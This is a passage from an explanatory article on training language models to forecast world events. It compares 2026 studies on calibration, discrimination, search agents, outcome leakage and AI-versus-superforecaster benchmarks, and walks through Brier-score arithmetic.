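The individual forecasts and outcomes would settle both questions. An analyst could use them to recalibrate the untrained model, the trained model and the market price, and any remaining differences would be due to discrimination. Some of the market's advantage must also come from having more evidence, since traders could read whole articles and much else, while the model saw only headlines. Giving a stronger forecaster the same headlines would show how much of the advantage came from the extra evidence.

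The model's forecasts may still contain information that the market price lacks. Combining a forecaster's predictions with the market's can improve on the market alone even when the forecaster has a worse Brier score, as in Foster and Hart's result on pairs of forecasters. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every question, at the market price plus one cent for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on $433 of bets, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Real trades, however, might have moved the price.

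Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the extra questions, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such questions make good training data. The results don't isolate the benefit of the extra questions for ReMax, because the model that trained on them also combined seven forecasts.

### When the untrained model is badly calibrated

The company's next experiment started with a more miscalibrated model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a language model had written from dated news articles. Another model, with access to later news, determined the outcomes. The reward was the log score. They tested the trained model on 500 more generated questions and on 293 written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

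| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Metaculus: trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Metaculus: untrained Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Generated questions: untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Generated questions: trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Generated questions: untrained Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model was barely better than always forecasting 50%. If its calibration gaps were of similar size across the probability scale, the reliability term fell by 0.036 on the Metaculus questions and 0.026 on the generated ones, slightly more than half of the improvement in each case. Uneven gaps would change these estimates, probably by increasing calibration's share of the improvement.

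In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a different group (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) later tested three models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. These were the Future-as-Label model, its untrained version, and OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for accuracy and for a low Brier score. They then recalibrated each model with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts. The last row is hypothetical and uses the share of test questions that resolved "yes".

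| | Brier score | Brier score, recalibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.661 |
| Future-as-Label | 0.137 | 0.134 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.141 | 0.633 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.663 |
| Always states 17% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning improved the larger model's Brier score by 0.021. After recalibration, the trained model was ahead by 0.003, so about 0.018 of the improvement came from better calibration. For the smaller model, better calibration accounted for about 0.026 of the 0.028 improvement. Correcting the untrained Qwen3-32B with a simple table gave the same Brier score as training it on 5,120 outcomes.

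This comparison puts the trained model at some disadvantage. The table came from earlier questions on the same two platforms, so it reflected how rarely the events they ask about happen, while the Future-as-Label model had learned from other questions. The models also appear to have received only the question text, without the news articles that the Future-as-Label model had been trained to use, in which case the comparison can't measure whether training made it better at weighing evidence.

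Neither repair carried over well to a new platform. The next table shows results on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

| | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.651 |
| Same, with the isotonic correction | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.651 |
| Future-as-Label | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.638 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.658 |

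On Kalshi questions, the Future-as-Label model was worse than its untrained version on every measure shown, and worse than always saying 50%, probably because the mix of cases had changed. All four forecasters picked the right side on only about 60% of Kalshi questions, which suggests that outcomes there were more evenly split. If so, a correction that lowers probabilities because most events on the old platforms didn't happen would lower them too far on Kalshi. This failure isn't inevitable, since OpenForecaster improved on its untrained version there in both calibration and discrimination.

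### A small model that corrects a larger one

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator in the last row is Dai and colleagues' own method. A one-billion-parameter language model reads the question and a larger model's forecast, then outputs a distribution over the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast. Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 resolved questions, using the outcome and the spread of human forecasts for each question. They report that it generally beats models fine-tuned for forecasting. On their main test, it scored 0.133 with Qwen3-32B's forecasts, against 0.137 for Future-as-Label.

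Because it reads the question, the small model also raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.686, which no table of corrections could have done. Two forecasts of 30% may need different corrections if one concerns a resignation within a week and the other an election that a candidate is leading. In a test without any initial forecast, the small model had an AUROC of 0.650 from the question alone, nearly as high as Qwen3-32B's. Combining the question with the initial forecast is like correcting the sepsis forecast separately for men and women.

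Most of the added discrimination in this case came from outcomes. The calibrator trained on outcomes alone had an AUROC of 0.684. Human forecasts contributed more when the initial forecasts came from Claude Sonnet 4. There, outcomes raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.732, and adding human forecasts raised it to 0.742.

The calibrator had an advantage on the main test because its training questions came from the same platforms. The Kalshi results are better evidence for the method, although even there OpenForecaster had a slightly higher AUROC (0.632) than the calibrator using Qwen3-8B's forecasts (0.620). The calibrator also raised the AUROC of the Future-as-Label model itself from 0.677 to 0.694, so reinforcement learning had not taught that model everything it could have learned from the questions.

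The average human forecast scored 0.061 on the main test, but it isn't a fair benchmark for the models. For Polymarket, Dai and colleagues calculated the human forecast from prices over the whole life of each market, including days when the outcome may have been nearly certain.

### Training with research already done

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions. Before training, Mantic's research agents collected and summarized news on each question. The model read the summary and used a tool to describe when the event might happen, as a weighted mixture of scenarios. This mixture determined the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, which gave more stable training than the log score.

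The post reports Metaculus baseline scores. If a forecaster gave the true outcome probability p, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

so always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. On questions from a spring 2025 tournament, training raised the average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. Always saying 18.8%, the share of similar events that had happened in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. These figures imply that about 23% of the test events happened, and a forecaster who knew that exact rate would also have scored about 23. The untrained model therefore already discriminated well.

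The scores can't show how much of the 7.2-point gain came from better calibration. One comparison suggests that the model did more than rescale its forecasts. The same kind of training gained only 3 points without the research summaries and the mixture tool. A model with little evidence could correct the scale of its forecasts just as well, so some of the larger gain probably came from better use of the research. But Mantic added the tool and the research together, and the tool changed how the model arrived at its numbers, so it may also explain some of the difference.

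The trained model also received 40% of the weight in the best five-forecast combination, alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which shows that its errors differed from theirs. It may have used different information, or its forecasts may just have had different noise that averaging cancels.

### Agents that learn to search

AlphaBet (October 2026) trains a model to find its own evidence, whereas all of the experiments above supplied evidence that someone else had chosen. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a news archive restricted to articles published before the forecast date, reads the ones it chooses, can run calculations, and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. Ye and colleagues trained it on 3,965 forecasting tasks drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events, usually with several forecast dates per event.

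On 230 later events, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale, and the share of top-ranked outcomes that came true rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have scored 0.771. The trained agent scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort (0.624), a much stronger general model, but considerably worse than the market.

Ye and colleagues divide the agent's avoidable loss into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the loss from not finding relevant articles. The reporting gap is all the loss that arises between the articles the agent found and the probabilities it states, including a mapping fault as well as reporting and extraction losses. To measure the two gaps, they saved the articles that the untrained and trained agents had found and gave them to several models that could not search.

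| Model making the forecast | Untrained agent's articles | Trained agent's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better when given the trained agent's articles. Outcome feedback had therefore improved the agent's search, which also helped models that the feedback had never trained. The better articles improved discrimination in a way that no change to the reports could. Better forecasting from the same articles contributed about four times as much, 0.058 to 0.060.

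Some of that larger gain was a mapping repair. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than equal probabilities would have, so it favored some outcomes more than its knowledge justified. Training improved this score by 0.035, to roughly the score for equal probabilities, so the model probably learned mostly to favor those outcomes less. The other 0.023 to 0.025 of the gain appeared only when the model had articles. It could have become better at reading them or at judging how far they should move a forecast.

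Training on fixed evidence did not teach GLM-4.5-Air to search. After Ye and colleagues trained it by OpenForecaster's method, with articles chosen in advance, its searches and other tool calls fell from 12.4 to 8.3 per forecast, and its Brier score rose to 0.765. Part of the rise in Brier score may come from the method's format, in which the model gives a probability for one answer and the remaining probability is divided equally.

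A prompting method called BLF achieved more than half of AlphaBet's improvement without outcome feedback. BLF has the untrained model keep a running record of its beliefs, averages four forecasts, and reached 0.671.

### How many outcomes it takes

If the true frequency of some type of event is p, the standard error of the frequency observed in n independent cases is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.7 and a standard error of one percentage point, n must be 0.21/0.0001, or 2,100. Even then, the observed frequency will differ from the true frequency by more than two points about one time in twenty.

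Rare events need more cases to estimate with the same relative precision, even though they need fewer for a standard error of one percentage point. At a frequency of 1%, 99 cases are enough for a one-point error, but that error is as large as the frequency itself. For a standard error of a tenth of the true frequency p, the number of cases must be 100(1 − p)/p, which is 43 at 70%, 9,900 at 1% and about 100,000 at 0.1%. The Brier score also gives a model little incentive to distinguish 1% from 2%, because saying 2% when the true probability is 1% worsens the average score by only 0.0001.

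The reward in reinforcement learning is just as noisy. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% instead of 75% lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0025. On a single event, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The better forecast's expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors only after about 1,300 similar events.

Calibration is usually the easier repair, partly because it can be estimated from outcomes pooled across subjects. If a model spreads 10,000 forecasts evenly over ten confidence levels, each level has 1,000 outcomes, enough to estimate a frequency near 70% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Learning a separate correction for each of 50 subjects leaves 20 outcomes per subject at each level if the forecasts are split evenly, and the standard error rises to about ten points. A model can learn faster if the subjects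 have something in common, but it has to discover what that is from the same noisy outcomes.

The calculation assumes independent cases, but the outcomes of questions about the same election or war are correlated. If the questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within each group, the number of cases required rises from 2,100 to about 11,600.

AlphaBet gets more training signal from each outcome by scoring forecasts made on several dates against it. This doesn't add independent outcomes, but it shows the model what evidence was available at different times before the event. Training on only one date per event worsened the Brier score from 0.626 to 0.668. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

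Training on human forecasts is another way to reduce noise, because a good crowd's estimate of 70% is a much steadier target than a single "yes" or "no". When Dai and colleagues trained their calibrator only on human forecasts, it did about as well as when they trained it on both forecasts and outcomes. But a model trained this way also learns the crowd's mistakes.

### Delay, leaks and repeated passes

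A model that learns only from new events must wait for them to happen. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that generates 500 questions each evening about events due to resolve the next day. An agent searches the web and makes forecasts, which the system stores. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes Brier rewards and updates the model.

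Over eight days, accuracy, Brier score and ECE improved in three models with three to eight billion parameters. The accuracy gain doesn't prove that the models discriminate better, because moving forecasts across 50% can raise accuracy without changing their order. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, for example, isotonic correction raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 79.6% to 82.3%. The trained agents also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions that did not ask for probabilities, which is stronger evidence of better discrimination. But the agents could look up prediction-market prices while searching, so they may have learned partly to find and copy the market's forecast.

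Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of the questions because no outcome was available when the system checked, even after a one-day wait. That left roughly 2,600 usable outcomes from eight days. Discarding these questions also teaches the model the wrong base rate if postponed or slowly reported events turn out differently from the rest. Questions about next year would provide no feedback for a year.

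Researchers usually train on past events to avoid waiting for new ones to resolve, but information about the outcome can then leak into the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the model's inputs, such as a misdated article, from leaks through its training data. Either kind makes a model look better calibrated and more discriminating than it would be on new events.

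The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose that in June a researcher collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?" Most will have resolved "yes", because a "no" usually has to wait until December. To prevent this, the 2025 Polymarket test included only questions originally scheduled to close before the researchers assembled their data. Turtel and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3 to flag questions whose headlines contained later information, and they started the test only after the last training question had resolved.

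Mantic's experiment lacked that last safeguard. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from spring 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but a research summary written for an autumn 2025 training question could easily mention what had happened in the spring. This may have inflated the gain from training, though the post does not indicate by how much.

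Turtel and colleagues found a related problem when they trained on the same questions more than once. The repeated passes led to severe overfitting because the model had in effect learned the questions' outcomes. The image networks of 2017 became overconfident in much the same way. The Future-as-Label model was also trained in a single pass, with 160 batches of 32 questions. AlphaBet's settings imply two to four passes in a run of 120 steps, but Ye and colleagues chose which version to keep by testing on 80 separate events.

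### AI systems against expert forecasters

As of December 1, 2026, the best AI systems and expert human forecasters showed no statistically significant difference in performance on Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer season, a gap far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

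ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a similar result in July 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the results as more consistent with equality than with AI being ahead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the benchmark compares improving models with a fixed human record. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026.

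The type of question matters too. ForecastBench takes some questions from regularly updated data series and others from prediction markets. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the market questions as of April 2026. ForecastBench supplies the market price with these questions, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecaster median, had clearly beaten the price as of August 11.

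These standings are weak evidence that outcome training helps. Thinking Machines noted in March 2026 that the most successful tournament systems combined careful research with general-purpose models not known to have been trained specifically to forecast.
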